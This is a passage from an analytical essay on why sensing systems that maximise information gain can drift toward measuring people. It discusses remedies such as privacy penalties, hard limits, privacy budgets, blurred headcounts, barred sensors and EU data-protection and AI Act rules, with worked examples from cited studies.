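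A similar method did well when tested against real readings. Hakim, Bumbaco and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal network design applied to monitoring and forecasting surface temperature in Antarctica*, looked for places where a reading would most reduce the variance of a weather model's temperatures. If Antarctica had no stations, the best region would be the Megadunes, in the interior. When they allowed for a set of existing stations, the method recommended other regions, including Ellsworth Land. Tardif, Hakim and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing observation network design predictions for monitoring Antarctic surface temperature*, then compared the predicted value of each of 18 existing stations with how much its readings actually reduced errors, and found a correlation of 0.98.

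Vostok, on the high eastern plateau, was the most informative station, and Rothera and Bellingshausen, on the Antarctic Peninsula, were the least. All three are staffed, while Dome A, which initially ranked near the top, is automatic, so staffing doesn't seem to affect a station's rank. Once the method accounted for Vostok, Dome A fell to the lower ranks because the two stations cover much of the same area. The method usually selected a station in a different area second: Elizabeth, an automatic station in West Antarctica.

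### When people are worth measuring

The Antarctic software did not choose people because what they do hardly affects the continent's temperature from day to day, and because its list of candidates contained only places. The first reason would have been enough, since a people counter would have gained zero bits even if the researchers had offered one.

With a different target, the same rule could lead to a different choice. Suppose the staff at Rothera wanted to predict the base's electricity use, and could install either another thermometer or a people counter in the canteen. The people counter might well provide more information about electricity use.

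The list of candidates also limits what the software can recommend. In *Data-driven Optimal Sensor Placement for Aerosol Monitoring in the UK*, Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of network to place five sensors for black carbon, or soot in the air. Every candidate was a map square on land, so the software could only recommend squares. It could not recommend recording what people do, although such a record could be informative because people produce much of the soot by driving and burning fuel.

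Let M be everything the system has already measured, P a reading of people, and S any other measurement on the list. A system that maximises information gain about its target Y chooses people next only if P is on the list and

I(Y; P | M) > I(Y; S | M) for every S.

The left side was probably above zero in all six cases, but nobody is known to have compared it with the right side in any of them.

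Real systems also have to estimate both sides, and the estimates can be poor. In the UK study, the rank correlation between a site's expected information gain and the actual improvement in predictions was 0.61 in easterly winds but only 0.08 in westerly ones. Estimates that weak could lead a system to turn to people too early, or fail to turn to them when they mattered.

### Four other explanations

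If *cheap general-purpose sensors* are the cause, measurement of people should increase as sensors become cheaper and easier to get, whether or not anyone has a good physical model. London and San Diego fit this explanation better than they fit the information objective. San Diego's units kept recording video even though the city never got reliable parking data from them. Goodman and Paul quote General Electric's boast that its streetlights "are actually data-gathering machines". But cheap hardware doesn't explain why an owner keeps the recordings, since Portland used the same units and kept no footage.

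The best-known commercial explanation is *surveillance capitalism*. Zuboff (2019) uses the term for a business model in which companies turn people's experience into data, use the data to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses. In her account, Google at first used its search records only to improve the search engine. After the dot-com crash, when investors were pressing for revenue, it began using them to target adverts. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

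Zuboff argues that competition then drove companies to collect more data, and later more varied data, from homes, cars, streets, faces and voices. Eventually they began to shape behaviour, because influencing what people do is the surest way to predict it. The search for variety resembles active learning, but the order is the opposite of drift, because Google started with people's online behaviour and moved out into the physical world to find more of it.

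She would probably also object to blaming an objective. When Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said that search engines keep users' data for some time, she replied that the business model does this, not the search engine. By the same reasoning, saying "the system maximises information" can hide the people who chose that goal and benefit from it. The warning is fair, but it doesn't refute the drift argument, which is about what happens after somebody has chosen the goal.

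If Zuboff is right, measurement of people should grow wherever businesses will pay for predictions about them. This helps explain TfL's hopes for advertising income and the data rights San Diego gave its vendor. It also explains better than information gain does why monitoring apps sent workers' details to advertising companies. But it explains little about the Tsinghua laboratory or the test cars, where nobody was selling predictions, or about UPS, which makes its money from parcels. Google's revenue is also weak evidence of how much the surplus data mattered, because the company was gaining users quickly in the same years.

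If *managers' wish for control* is the cause, measurement should concentrate on people who take orders, identify them individually, and continue after their behaviour has become predictable. UPS fits all three predictions, and its seat-belt sensors are an example of measurement continuing after behaviour has become predictable. Control can also work through contracts, since an employer can't enforce a rule about idling or seat belts without some way to check. *Big Other* (Zuboff, 2015) discusses Google chief economist Hal Varian's list of uses for data, which includes "new contractual forms due to better monitoring". At Meta, control explains why employees at first couldn't refuse the recording, but not why the company wanted to record dropdown menus.

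*Police demand* should lead to cameras where crimes happen, images that identify people, and storage long enough for an investigation. San Diego's 2023 project matches this closely. So does the mayor's 2020 decision to keep the video running for the police after the traffic data had stopped, since a system built to predict traffic would have kept the traffic data. But the police had no part in choosing the original camera locations, so their demand doesn't explain why the city bought the cameras.

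The information objective fits the laboratory, Meta and test-car cases best, because there the people in charge wanted the readings for what they would reveal about the target. In the laboratory and at Meta, though, people judged what the readings would reveal without calculating any bits.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they often predict the same sensor in the same place. Their predictions differ when a system's physical model improves. Only the drift argument gives a reason to expect that better data on weather and equipment would make a system more likely to measure people, even if sensor prices stay the same and managers, police and advertisers want no more data than before.

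A property company with 200 similar office buildings could test this by giving 100 of them, chosen at random, better weather forecasts and equipment meters. All 200 managers would then choose any further sensors from one catalogue, at fixed prices and under the same rules about who may see the data. After two years, the company would count the occupancy sensors in each group. The random choice matters because better models and cheaper sensors tend to arrive together, and a company that invests in either may also be keener to supervise its staff.

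If the two groups bought equally many occupancy sensors, the drift argument could still be right about software. In the earlier four-part building, measuring the physical causes raised the occupancy sensor's gain in bits but not the squared error it removed, so managers who cared about squared error would have no reason to change their minds. The company could therefore let software choose sensors by information gain in some of the buildings. Such software will always choose occupancy sensors when they offer the largest gain, so the useful result would be how often that happens in real buildings, with their noise and imperfect sensors.

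No published study appears to have run this test or anything close to it. Tardif and colleagues use the closest method, showing how the value of one measurement changes once others are in place, but they measure only temperatures. The Tsinghua experiment varied how well the software counted people without changing the model of the building. The trials with delivery and lorry drivers varied the feedback drivers received, not how much the company knew about its vehicles.

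### How much six cases can show

The six cases can't show how often drift happens, because they were chosen because somebody had ended up measuring people. Monitoring is so common that such cases are easy to find, whatever their cause. According to LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You*, employers electronically monitor more than two-thirds of US workers. Among six workers picked at random, one would expect at least four to be monitored, even if information gain played no part in their employers' decisions.

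The selection may also leave out cases that fit the argument well. Much of what is known about London, San Diego, UPS and Meta comes from journalists, unions and campaigners, who investigate complaints. If a building's software recommended a few occupancy counters to improve its forecasts, and the manager installed them, probably nobody would write about it.

For a fairer sample, researchers could list systems that rank measurements by information gain, without first looking at what they measured. They could then count how many had the option of measuring people, and how many of those did so. Many would not have had that option, judging by the Antarctic and UK studies and by Krause and colleagues' earlier work on laboratory temperatures and rainfall. The list might also be short. Even for weather stations, where the methods are well developed, Tardif and colleagues report that people typically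 decide what to install and where by subjective judgement or for practical reasons such as cost.

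## Charging the system for intrusion

The drift argument assumes that the objective includes no penalty for measuring people, so one remedy is to add one. The system then subtracts a *privacy cost*, a number assigned to what a measurement reveals about people, from the information it expects to gain. *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (Krause and Horvitz, 2010) develops this approach for web search. A search for "jaguar" could mean the car or the animal, and knowing whether the person often reads about cars helps the search engine tell which.

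Their objective is

F(A) = U(A) − λC(A).

A is the set of personal details, or attributes, that the search engine uses. U(A) is the benefit, measured as the information gain about which page the person will click on after typing a query. C(A) is the privacy cost, which combines a rating of how sensitive each attribute is with the chance that someone who saw the attributes could guess whose they were. λ converts this cost into bits. (In Sadigh's formula, λ weighted the driving reward instead.) If λ is zero, the system maximises information gain alone. As λ increases, the system gives up more information to protect people.

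### Shrinking benefits and growing risks

The benefit usually has diminishing returns. If the search engine already has a record that someone is a student, adding their age group helps little. Diminishing returns are certain if the attributes are independent of one another among people who want the same page.

Each additional attribute a system learns about a person raises the risk of identification by more than the last. Suppose 1,024 people differ in ten independent yes-or-no attributes, each of which splits the group in half. Someone who knows none of a person's attributes has a 0.1% chance of guessing who it is. Learning the first attribute raises the chance to 0.2%, the ninth raises it to 50%, and the tenth makes identification certain.

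Measuring this risk in bits would hide the acceleration, because each attribute removes exactly one bit. Krause and Horvitz give the example of gender, which halves the number of possible searchers whether there are a billion or two, but identifies someone only if there are two.

The score F can fall as the system adds attributes, because the penalty for intrusion can outgrow the benefit. Greedy selection is then no longer guaranteed to reach 63% of the best possible score. Krause and Horvitz instead use a search that adds or removes one attribute at a time until the score stops improving. This search is guaranteed to reach about a third of the best possible score if F has diminishing returns and is never negative.

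### What the search data showed

The researchers tested the method on 247,684 queries from 9,523 volunteers in a Microsoft data-sharing programme. They used 31 attributes, covering demographics, search habits and topics of interest. When they ignored privacy, the information gain levelled off at about 1.92 bits after 14 attributes.

To set λ, they surveyed people within Microsoft and received 1,451 responses. They asked how sensitive people would find it to share their location, at levels of detail from region to home address, and how much better the search engine would have to get before people would share something that sensitive. They counted a doubling of the search engine's performance as one bit. They then compared the answers with how far each level of detail narrowed down the searchers in their data. This gave a λ of about 5.12, so raising the chance of identification by ten percentage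 points offsets about half a bit of improvement in search performance.

With intrusion penalized at that rate, the search selected seven attributes that together gained about 1.4 bits, or 73% of the 1.92 bits. They included the person's age group, whether the person searched every day, and whether they had made the same query before. Occupation was the most informative single attribute, but the search dropped it because respondents considered it sensitive and it added too little information beyond the others.

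The seven attributes scored 0.83, compared with 0.57 for search statistics alone. The full set of topic interests scored −1.73, probably because the combination often identified a single searcher. The condition that no set may score below zero therefore did not hold in the researchers' own data. Raising every score by the same amount would satisfy the condition but could weaken the guarantee.

The size of the charge is less certain than the method. The survey's respondents worked for Microsoft, which ran a search engine. The survey also described an unusually safe arrangement, in which the search engine would use the information for one query and then discard it. People might want much more in return for a lasting record. The respondents considered storing even the topics of the pages they visited more sensitive than sharing their city or birth year. They were most sensitive about revealing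 whether they were searching from work, perhaps because the survey reached them through their employer.

### How better physical models outrun a fixed charge

When returns diminish, a charge high enough to exclude an attribute on the first day stays high enough, because the attribute can only become less informative. But in the building whose energy use has four parts, the occupancy sensor becomes more informative as the other sensors are installed.

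Suppose the designer adds a fixed charge of 0.5 bits for measuring the occupants. Like the manager's earlier half-bit threshold, it excludes the occupancy sensor when the sensor's gain is 0.12 bits, and still does when adding the weather sensor raises the gain to 0.35. Once the equipment sensor is in place too, the better physical models raise the gain to 2.04 bits, or 1.54 after the charge, and the system selects the occupancy sensor.

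The charge can fail well before those models are complete, because the occupancy sensor gains more than half a bit as soon as the rest of the unexplained variance falls below the occupants' 16 units. If the weather were fully measured, an equipment sensor that captured just over 40% of the equipment's contribution would bring the variance below that threshold. A charge of 2.1 bits would keep the occupancy sensor out of this building, but the sensor would gain 5.3 bits if the noise variance were 0.01 instead of 1.

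Krause and Horvitz's accelerating cost wouldn't solve this, because it rises with the amount of information the system has about people, and the weather and equipment sensors in this example provide none. Planning ahead wouldn't help either. With the 0.5-bit charge, all three sensors together are worth 2.86 bits, compared with 1.32 for the weather and equipment sensors alone. A system that could use all three and compared every possible set would therefore measure people on the first day.

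### Charging in squared error

One fix is to measure the benefit in squared error, since the occupancy sensor always removes 16 units of it. The table compares the 0.5-bit charge with a charge of 20 units.

| Already measured | Gain in bits | After a charge of 0.5 bits | Squared error removed | After a charge of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | −0.38 | 16 | −4 |
| Weather | 0.35 | −0.15 | 16 | −4 |
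| Weather and equipment | 2.04 | +1.54 | 16 | −4 |

Any charge above 16 units keeps the sensor out, however good the physical models become. A fixed charge suits a manager whose losses follow squared error. For a manager who pays a penalty for every unit over or under, the sensor's value rises from 0.8 to 3.1 as the other sensors are installed, so a fixed charge of 2 would eventually be too low to exclude it. A charge in pounds can also go out of date. At £10 a year per unit of squared error, the sensor is worth £160 a year and a £200 charge excludes it, but if errors became twice as expensive, the sensor would be worth £320 and the same charge would no longer keep it out.

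### Setting a hard limit

The other repair is to stop trading privacy against information altogether above a certain point. The system maximises U(A) subject to

C(A) ≤ B,

where B is a *hard constraint*, a limit that no amount of information gain can buy out. If the occupancy sensor's privacy cost is above B, the system rejects it at 2.04 bits just as it did at 0.12. Krause and Horvitz suggest solving this version by trying different values of λ until the cost fits under the limit, though their one-third guarantee doesn't cover it.

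That guarantee doesn't carry over to the building, because a sensor there adds more information when others are already in place. Suppose every sensor carried a charge of 0.7 bits. No sensor alone would gain enough to cover its charge, so a search that adds one at a time would choose none, even though all three together would gain 3.36 bits for a charge of 2.1. The software can check every combination of three sensors but not of a hundred, and with that many, nothing guarantees how good its choice will be.

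*Privacy-Aware Smart Cameras* (Qin, Esterle and Pournaras, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation of street cameras that choose which way to point over a square kilometre containing private areas. The soft version penalized pointing a camera at a private spot as much as leaving a public spot unwatched. In the hard version, each camera discarded directions that included private areas before choosing. This reduced the private area in view by an average of 95.33% and total coverage of the public areas by only 3.38%.

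The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of hard limits, because the soft version penalized intrusion so lightly. A heavier penalty might have closed much of the gap. The hard version also allowed some intrusion, letting the edges of a camera's view overlap a private area so that every camera would have a permitted direction.

In offices, designers can limit intrusion before any software runs by restricting which sensors it can consider. *Optimizing Occupancy Sensor Placement in Smart Environments* (Lu and Radke, 2026) describes software that selects locations for a given number of sensors so that they count people accurately in each zone. The sensors are low-resolution devices that measure distances with light, chosen partly to protect privacy. The software can't place a camera instead, even if a camera would count more accurately.

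### Privacy budgets

A *privacy budget* limits the total use of a person's data, and each use reduces what remains. A limit on each request alone wouldn't stop a system from asking about the same person repeatedly. Most such budgets rely on differential privacy, which Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) explain in *Differential Privacy* using a number, ε. Including one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The software ensures this by adding random noise to its answers.

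At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of some harm from the results could rise to at most 1.11 in a thousand. The ε values add up, so ten such queries would use up a budget of 1, where the factor is 2.7. Hsu and colleagues found that researchers had tested methods with ε from 0.01 to 7, often without explaining why. At 7 the factor is about 1,100, so a system can have a privacy budget and still protect people very little. The budget also covers only what the answers reveal, and the sensors may have collected far more.

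*Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) combines a penalty with a limit in an algorithm that chooses which record to query next. Each record's score is its estimated usefulness plus an exploration bonus that shrinks in proportion to the record's remaining budget. Once the budget is gone, the score becomes minus infinity. Using up the budget doesn't reduce the usefulness estimate, so the algorithm can keep querying a very informative person's record until its budget runs out.

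A penalty alone doesn't ensure that a system stays within a budget. *When to spend privacy* (2026) compares ways of spreading a fixed privacy budget over the steps of training a model. The penalty-based method needed a second stage to rescale the amounts spent at each step so that they added up to the budget.

Averages can also hide serious harm to individuals. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) notes that a cap on the average information leaked is weaker than a worst-case guarantee such as differential privacy. Suppose a sensor in an office of 1,000 people recognises the only wheelchair user but can't tell anyone else apart. It leaks 0.011 bits on average, although it identifies the wheelchair user every time. Krause and Horvitz's measure of identification, which is also an average, would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and at their λ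 the penalty for completely exposing that person would be 0.005 bits.

### Protecting the most informative person

Singla, Horvitz and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stochastic Privacy* that greedy selection is certain to choose the most informative person, whatever that person would have preferred. They propose instead to guarantee each user a maximum chance of having their data logged, such as one in 10,000.

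They tested two ways of keeping that promise on seven million users of a search engine. The goal was to select up to 50 experts on business topics from among these users to help improve local results. One method draws about 700 users at random and then selects greedily among them. The other finds the most informative user, groups that user with the 9,999 most similar ones, and picks one of the group at random. Both methods performed nearly as well as ordinary greedy selection and clearly better than random selection.

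This works because most people in such a large population have close substitutes. If only one person had the information, no method that kept the promise could yield more than one ten-thousandth of the benefit on average. A company trying to record a rare office job, as Meta might have wanted to, would be in nearly the same position and would have to break the promise or go without the recording.

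### Who sets the price

Krause and Horvitz chose a convenient case, because the person who gives up some privacy also gets the better search results. In an office, the manager saves on energy while the occupants are observed. Subtracting a privacy penalty inside the software doesn't compensate them. If the manager also chooses λ, the mathematics allows a value close to zero.

Companies that use privacy budgets face the same conflict. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) divides a firm-wide budget among experiments on consumers so as to get more clicks. This may use the budget efficiently, but it doesn't show that the total is fair to the consumers.

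Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, argue that the balance between privacy and accuracy in official statistics should reflect the interests of society as a whole. People can't refuse to take part in a census, so the calculation has to include everyone's loss of privacy as well as everyone's benefit from accurate figures. The agency should add protection until the harm from any further loss of accuracy would equal the benefit of the added privacy. Office workers can't easily avoid their building's sensors either, which is a good reason to give them or their representatives a say in setting λ.

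Charging a system for intrusion requires knowing what privacy is worth to people. Abowd and Schmutte say that this needs much better evidence. Theoretical work often assumes that the information is already available. Hsu and colleagues suppose that people can estimate their expected losses from a study, and Wang, Ying and Zhang (2018), in *The Value of Privacy*, calculate the smallest payment that would buy a given amount of privacy if everyone's cost function were public knowledge.

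One way to set a price on intrusion is to ask people for bids. Singla and Krause (2013), in *Incentives for Privacy Tradeoff in Community Sensing*, surveyed 650 online workers about sharing their location with a project to monitor air quality. The 487 who were willing to take part named prices between $1 and $500. They then used these bids to simulate a system that repeatedly selects the person with the largest expected gain per dollar. Under the system's payment rule, nobody can earn more on average by misstating their price.

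But honest bids can still be poorly informed, and these were answers to a hypothetical question. The bids also leave out the quarter of workers who said no, some of whom might not have accepted any price, so an average would understate how much the whole group minds being located. Selecting by gain per dollar also favours people who ask for little, who may do so because they need the money.

### People who were never asked

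Even a fair penalty for intruding on each participant can miss the privacy that other people lose. Suppose ten people share an office and nine agree to wear badges that report when they are in. If all nine badges report in and a counter at the door shows ten people inside, the data reveal that the tenth is there too. A penalty that covers only the badge wearers would not include the tenth person's loss of privacy.

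Economists call such a side effect an externality. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) defines the data externality on a consumer as the effect of other consumers' decisions to share their data. It is negative if the shared data only help a seller learn about that consumer. Refusing to take part may not help much, and *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) adds that a refusal can arouse suspicion.

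Externalities also distort the market price of data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that as a company collects data on similar people, it can infer more about everyone else, so each remaining person's data becomes less valuable to it. People then rationally sell their data for little, because the company can already infer most of what they would reveal. They therefore share too much, at a price below the data's value to society. A designer who took λ from market prices would build this error into the system.

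Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, analyses the effect on people who never dealt with the company that shared the data. In one example, customers value an insurance policy at either 3 or 1, and the insurer charges 3 whenever it thinks the chance that a customer values it at 3 is above one in three. Suppose it puts a woman's chance at 30% and charges her 1. A shop then shares data about a similar customer, the insurer raises its estimate for the woman to 35%, and her price triples. Other people gain because the data lower the insurer's estimate for them.

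In Sun's model, the best policy is to let each customer veto the use of someone else's record in setting her own price. This does better than either a ban or free disclosure, because people block the uses that harm them and accept those that help. The policy would be hard to apply in a building, because a controller can't leave someone out of a headcount without first identifying them, whereas an insurer can ignore a record when it quotes one customer's price.

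### Putting a price on a right

The deeper objection is that λ allows a right to be traded for a benefit. For any finite λ, a large enough benefit justifies any intrusion, even one the people affected would never accept. *Privacy Data Pricing* (2025) describes a shift toward treating privacy as a commodity that individuals sell for compensation. The penalised objective goes further, since the system can take privacy without the person's agreement or any payment.

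The economic reply is that the trade-off remains even if no one puts a price on intrusion. Abowd and Schmutte point out that publishing more statistics, more accurately, always reduces privacy, so an agency that publishes anything useful has already accepted some loss. Similarly, if a manager installs the occupancy sensor to save £160 a year in an office of 40 people, the decision makes sense only if the harm of being counted is worth less than £4 a year per person on average. Writing that figure down at least lets the occupants dispute it.

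The reply is persuasive for small intrusions, such as an anonymous count at a door, where it is reasonable to trade some privacy for comfort or lower bills. It is much weaker for identifying or following people, especially if they can't leave and someone else keeps the savings. Even if every decision implicitly puts a value on privacy, that doesn't mean the person deciding was entitled to set it. A designer can respect both arguments by charging the system for minor intrusions and putting a hard limit on serious ones, as long as the manager who wants the readings can't change the charge or the limit.

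## Blurring, barring and stopping measurement

A designer can also limit intrusion without working out what privacy is worth. The system can blur its readings of people before anyone uses them, leave some measurements off its list of candidates, or stop measuring once further readings would not change anyone's decisions.

### Distorting a headcount

A headcount contains no names, but it can still show where a particular person is. Suppose the counts show two people in a meeting room, and a minute later one person there and one in Maria's private office. The person who left was almost certainly Maria. *Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work that recovered people's movements from counts with over 90% accuracy, using an office directory and knowledge of their habits.

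Their remedy is to change the counts before the building stores or transmits them. For each zone, software takes the true number of people, Y, and draws a reported number, V, at random from a table of probabilities. The heating controller receives only V. If two people are present, V might usually be two and sometimes one or three.

The researchers choose the table that minimises

Σ I(Y; V),

the information that the reported counts carry about the true ones, added up over all the zones. Under their assumptions, this equals the information that the reports carry about where everyone is at that moment.

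Two limits keep the controller working properly. First, whatever the true count, using V instead of Y may raise the expected energy cost by no more than a set amount, Δ. A larger Δ allows more noise. Second, the temperature must end up close to what it would have been with the true count, because the controller plans repeatedly and each plan starts from the temperature at the end of the last one. The software minimises information about people, with good control as the constraint, which reverses the roles in the selection rule behind the drift argument.

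Jia and colleagues tested the design on location records from four people in an office building with 15 zones. Between 67% and 85% of each person's movements began or ended at their own office, so the counts revealed a lot about individuals. The simulated attacker was an insider who knew the office directory, each person's habits and the table of probabilities. With the true counts, the attacker located people correctly 96.81% of the time, but always guessing that everyone was outside the building would have been right 77% of the time. As the software added noise, the attacker's accuracy fell towards 77%.

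The simulated rooms stayed between 24 and 26°C at every level of noise, with an average extra cost below Δ. A fixed timetable that assumed full occupancy during working hours revealed nothing about individuals but cost considerably more. The researchers also simulated an inaccurate people counter to test whether a cheap sensor's errors would protect privacy. These errors worked about as well as the designed noise when there was little distortion, but led to higher costs when privacy had to be strong.

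A test with four people and a simulated heating system is weak evidence for a whole office block. The design also protects people only from those who see the reported counts. If a camera supplies the true count, it still films everyone, and somebody has to make sure the video isn't kept.

### What a coarser count costs

In the building whose energy use has four parts, suppose the manager replaces the perfect occupancy sensor with a coarse count whose error has a variance of 4. Of the occupants' 16 units of variance, it removes

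16² / (16 + 4) = 12.8.

With the weather and equipment already measured, the coarse count reduces the remaining variance from 17 to 4.2, whereas the perfect sensor would reduce it to 1. The count's information gain is ½ log₂(17/4.2), or 1.01 bits, about half of the perfect sensor's 2.04. At £10 a year per unit of squared error, the coarse count is worth £128 a year to the manager, only a fifth less than the perfect sensor's £160.

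A system that maximises bits would choose the exact sensor over the blurred one if both cost the same, so the designer has to impose the blur. Blurring weakens the drift but does not end it. The coarse count gains 0.09 bits on the first day, but 1.01 bits once the other sensors are in place, which still passes the manager's half-bit threshold.

### Estimates that leak less

Distorting the headcount is little use if another sensor gives it away. Weng, Nekouei and Johansson (2023), in *Optimal Privacy-Aware Dynamic Estimation*, demonstrate this with carbon dioxide. In their simulation, the gas follows the rule

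next level = 0.75 × current level + 0.2 × number of people + a small random change.

Anyone who knows the rule can use it to work out the number of people from the readings. If the level goes from 0.4 to 0.7, 0.3 is left over from before, and the other 0.4 must come from two people. The simulated sensor's errors mean that an estimate from one pair of readings would typically be off by about two-thirds of a person. A longer series gives a better estimate because people tend to stay where they are, and the researchers' software tracked occupancy closely.

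They therefore designed an estimator that shares a slightly altered carbon dioxide level. It minimises the error in that level plus a penalty for how much the whole series of estimates reveals about occupancy. In a simulated room with up to two people, it produced smaller errors than adding ordinary random noise for the same protection, partly because it accounts for what an outsider could already have worked out from earlier estimates.

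Nekouei, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-aware Minimum Error Probability Estimation*, had used a limit in place of a penalty. Their estimator makes as few mistakes as possible about the quantity it publishes, while keeping

H(private quantity | published estimate) ≥ H₀.

This floor protects against every method of guessing, by a version of Fano's inequality, which the mobility researchers used to find the limits of prediction. For example, a headcount with 16 equally likely values has 4 bits of entropy. If the published estimate must leave at least 3 bits of uncertainty, an outsider will guess the headcount wrong at least half the time ((3 − 1)/4). The researchers suggest similar protection for household electricity data, which can reveal whether anyone is at home.

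Sometimes the secret is who supplied a reading. *Privacy-Preserving State Estimation with Crowd Sensors* (Farokhi, 2025) considers estimates built from volunteers' devices, which report one at a time. In its simulation, two sensors of very different quality measure a room's temperature one at a time, in random order. An attacker who knows the true temperature can guess that a large error came from the worse sensor. This attack was right two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Farokhi proves that adding enough noise can reduce the leakage to any level above zero, but more noise makes the temperature estimate worse.

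### Where blurring would have helped

This remedy suits the Tsinghua laboratory best. Its controller used the same rule for relaxing the temperature whether the room held one person or ten, so reporting five people instead of three would hardly have mattered. Reporting an occupied room as empty would have mattered, but a well-designed table would make that mistake rare.

San Diego's streetlights already turned video into anonymous traffic codes, but this protected nobody because the units also kept the video. Transport for London could blur the crowding figures in its app without losing much, but it would still track phones to produce its route counts.

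Blurring the records at UPS would have defeated their purpose, because supervisors used them to correct particular drivers. Blurring could be dangerous in a self-driving car, which has to predict whether the driver beside it will yield.

### Taking people off the list

Barring removes a measurement from the candidates before the software calculates anything. In the four-part building, the manager loses everything the occupancy sensor would have provided, which is 2.04 bits, or £160 a year. But the rule is easy to check, since an inspector only has to look for the sensor.

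A designer can also narrow the target so that it doesn't depend on what people do. Suppose the system has to predict only how much energy use is due to the weather and how much is due to the equipment. The occupants' behaviour is independent of both amounts, so an occupancy sensor on its own provides no information about the target.

However, this can fail if the system learns from the building's total energy meter. The reading includes the occupants' share, which hides the physical part the system is meant to estimate. An occupancy sensor would let the software subtract that share, reducing the variance of the physical part from 14.3 units to 1.0. The sensor would therefore provide 1.93 bits, nearly as much as before the designer narrowed the target. Measuring the weather and the equipment directly avoids the problem.

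### Necessary for what?

EU law has rules that resemble both approaches. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *purpose limitation* requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use the data later in ways incompatible with them. *Data minimisation* restricts organisations to data necessary for those purposes. Purpose limitation has exceptions. Scientific research, statistics and public archives generally count as compatible uses with safeguards, and consent or a specific law can permit a new purpose. Neither principle covers truly anonymous data.

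Data minimisation is only as strict as the purpose the data is collected for. A manager who wants to keep an office comfortable probably needs only a count of the people on each floor. If the stated purpose is instead to forecast energy use as accurately as possible, the manager could argue that every additional bit of data is necessary. A regulator might well reject this argument, but the principle doesn't define how accurate a forecast needs to be.

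Regulators do act on workplace monitoring. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that France's highest administrative court reduced a GDPR fine against Amazon over warehouse monitoring from €32 million to €15 million in December 2025. The site reads the case as showing that a monitoring tool's legality depends heavily on how precisely the company defines the tool's functions and which data it keeps.

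### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act goes further by banning employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. The ban also covers hiring, and it applies however useful the inference would be, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban responds to the weak science behind emotion inference and the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

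In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. A medical purpose doesn't include general monitoring for stress or burnout, and safety means protecting life and health, not property. An employer that relies on an exception can't use the data for anything else. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. A shop may use it on its customers if it doesn't also track its staff.

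Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions under the ban, so it doesn't cover software that detects a sleepy driver. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines treat typing style and posture as biometric data, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they exclude inferences from written text. An employer therefore can't use AI to infer anger from how someone types, but could infer it from the words without breaking this ban. Freshfields says the guidelines also include intentions, such as a plan to resign, while the Future of Privacy Forum finds this unclear. Marassi (2025) points out in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* that the guidelines aren't binding.

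The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but enforcement has lagged. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the enforcement rules, and says that in May member states were still designating the responsible authorities. The amendments known as the AI Omnibus left the ban in place, and it is still listed as a prohibited practice on the Commission's *AI Act* web page. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

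Data protection law had already produced a similar result in 2022, when Hungary's regulator ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing the emotions of employees and customers in voice recordings.

### How a barred variable comes back

In May 2026 Italy's data protection authority issued a warning about a product that inferred stress from text. According to PPC Land, the product was a plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams made by the start-up Myndoor. Employees chose whether to switch it on, and their employer could see only a weekly report on the whole workforce, and only if at least ten people were using the plug-in.

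The authority found too little evidence of a violation to impose a fine. Only one company had received a report, and that company couldn't have identified anyone from it. But the authority couldn't rule out that other employers would identify people from theirs. For example, if ten people's stress scores average 4 and adding an eleventh person raises the average to 4.5, the newcomer's score must be 9.5, assuming the others' haven't changed. The authority warned that giving such reports to employers would probably violate the GDPR and Italian employment law, which forbids employers to collect information irrelevant to the job. It also cited the AI Act's ban, even though the Commission's guidelines exclude written text from it.

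Here the words served as a *proxy variable*, a quantity that can stand in for another because the two are correlated. Barring a measurement can make its proxies more valuable. In the four-part building, suppose a carbon dioxide sensor has a correlation of 0.9 with the occupants' energy use and provides no other information about the total. The sensor adds nothing if the exact occupancy sensor is installed, but if the designer bars the occupancy sensor, it adds 1.04 bits once the weather and equipment are known. This is slightly more than the deliberately coarse count adds, and the system selects the carbon dioxide sensor for the same reason.

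To prevent this, the designer has to limit what all the readings together reveal about people:

I(people's behaviour; all readings) ≤ a chosen limit.

The work on blurring provides ways to estimate the left side. A limit of zero would usually be too strict, because even a weather station reveals something about attendance if fewer people come to the office when it snows.

Something similar happened at UPS, where distraction sensors can partly replace the barred driver-facing cameras, and at Meta, where European employees' messages could still appear on American colleagues' screens.

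Barring could have made the largest difference in San Diego. If the city had stored no video, as in Portland, the police would have had no recordings to request, but they would also have lacked evidence they say was essential in 100 cases. The emotion ban probably wouldn't have changed any of the six cases, because nobody in those cases set out to infer emotions at work.

### Knowing when to stop

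A system can use value of information to decide when to stop measuring. If the best action is the same for every possible sensor reading, the reading is worth nothing for that decision. More generally, the system should continue only while the value of some remaining measurement, or combination of measurements, outweighs its drawbacks.

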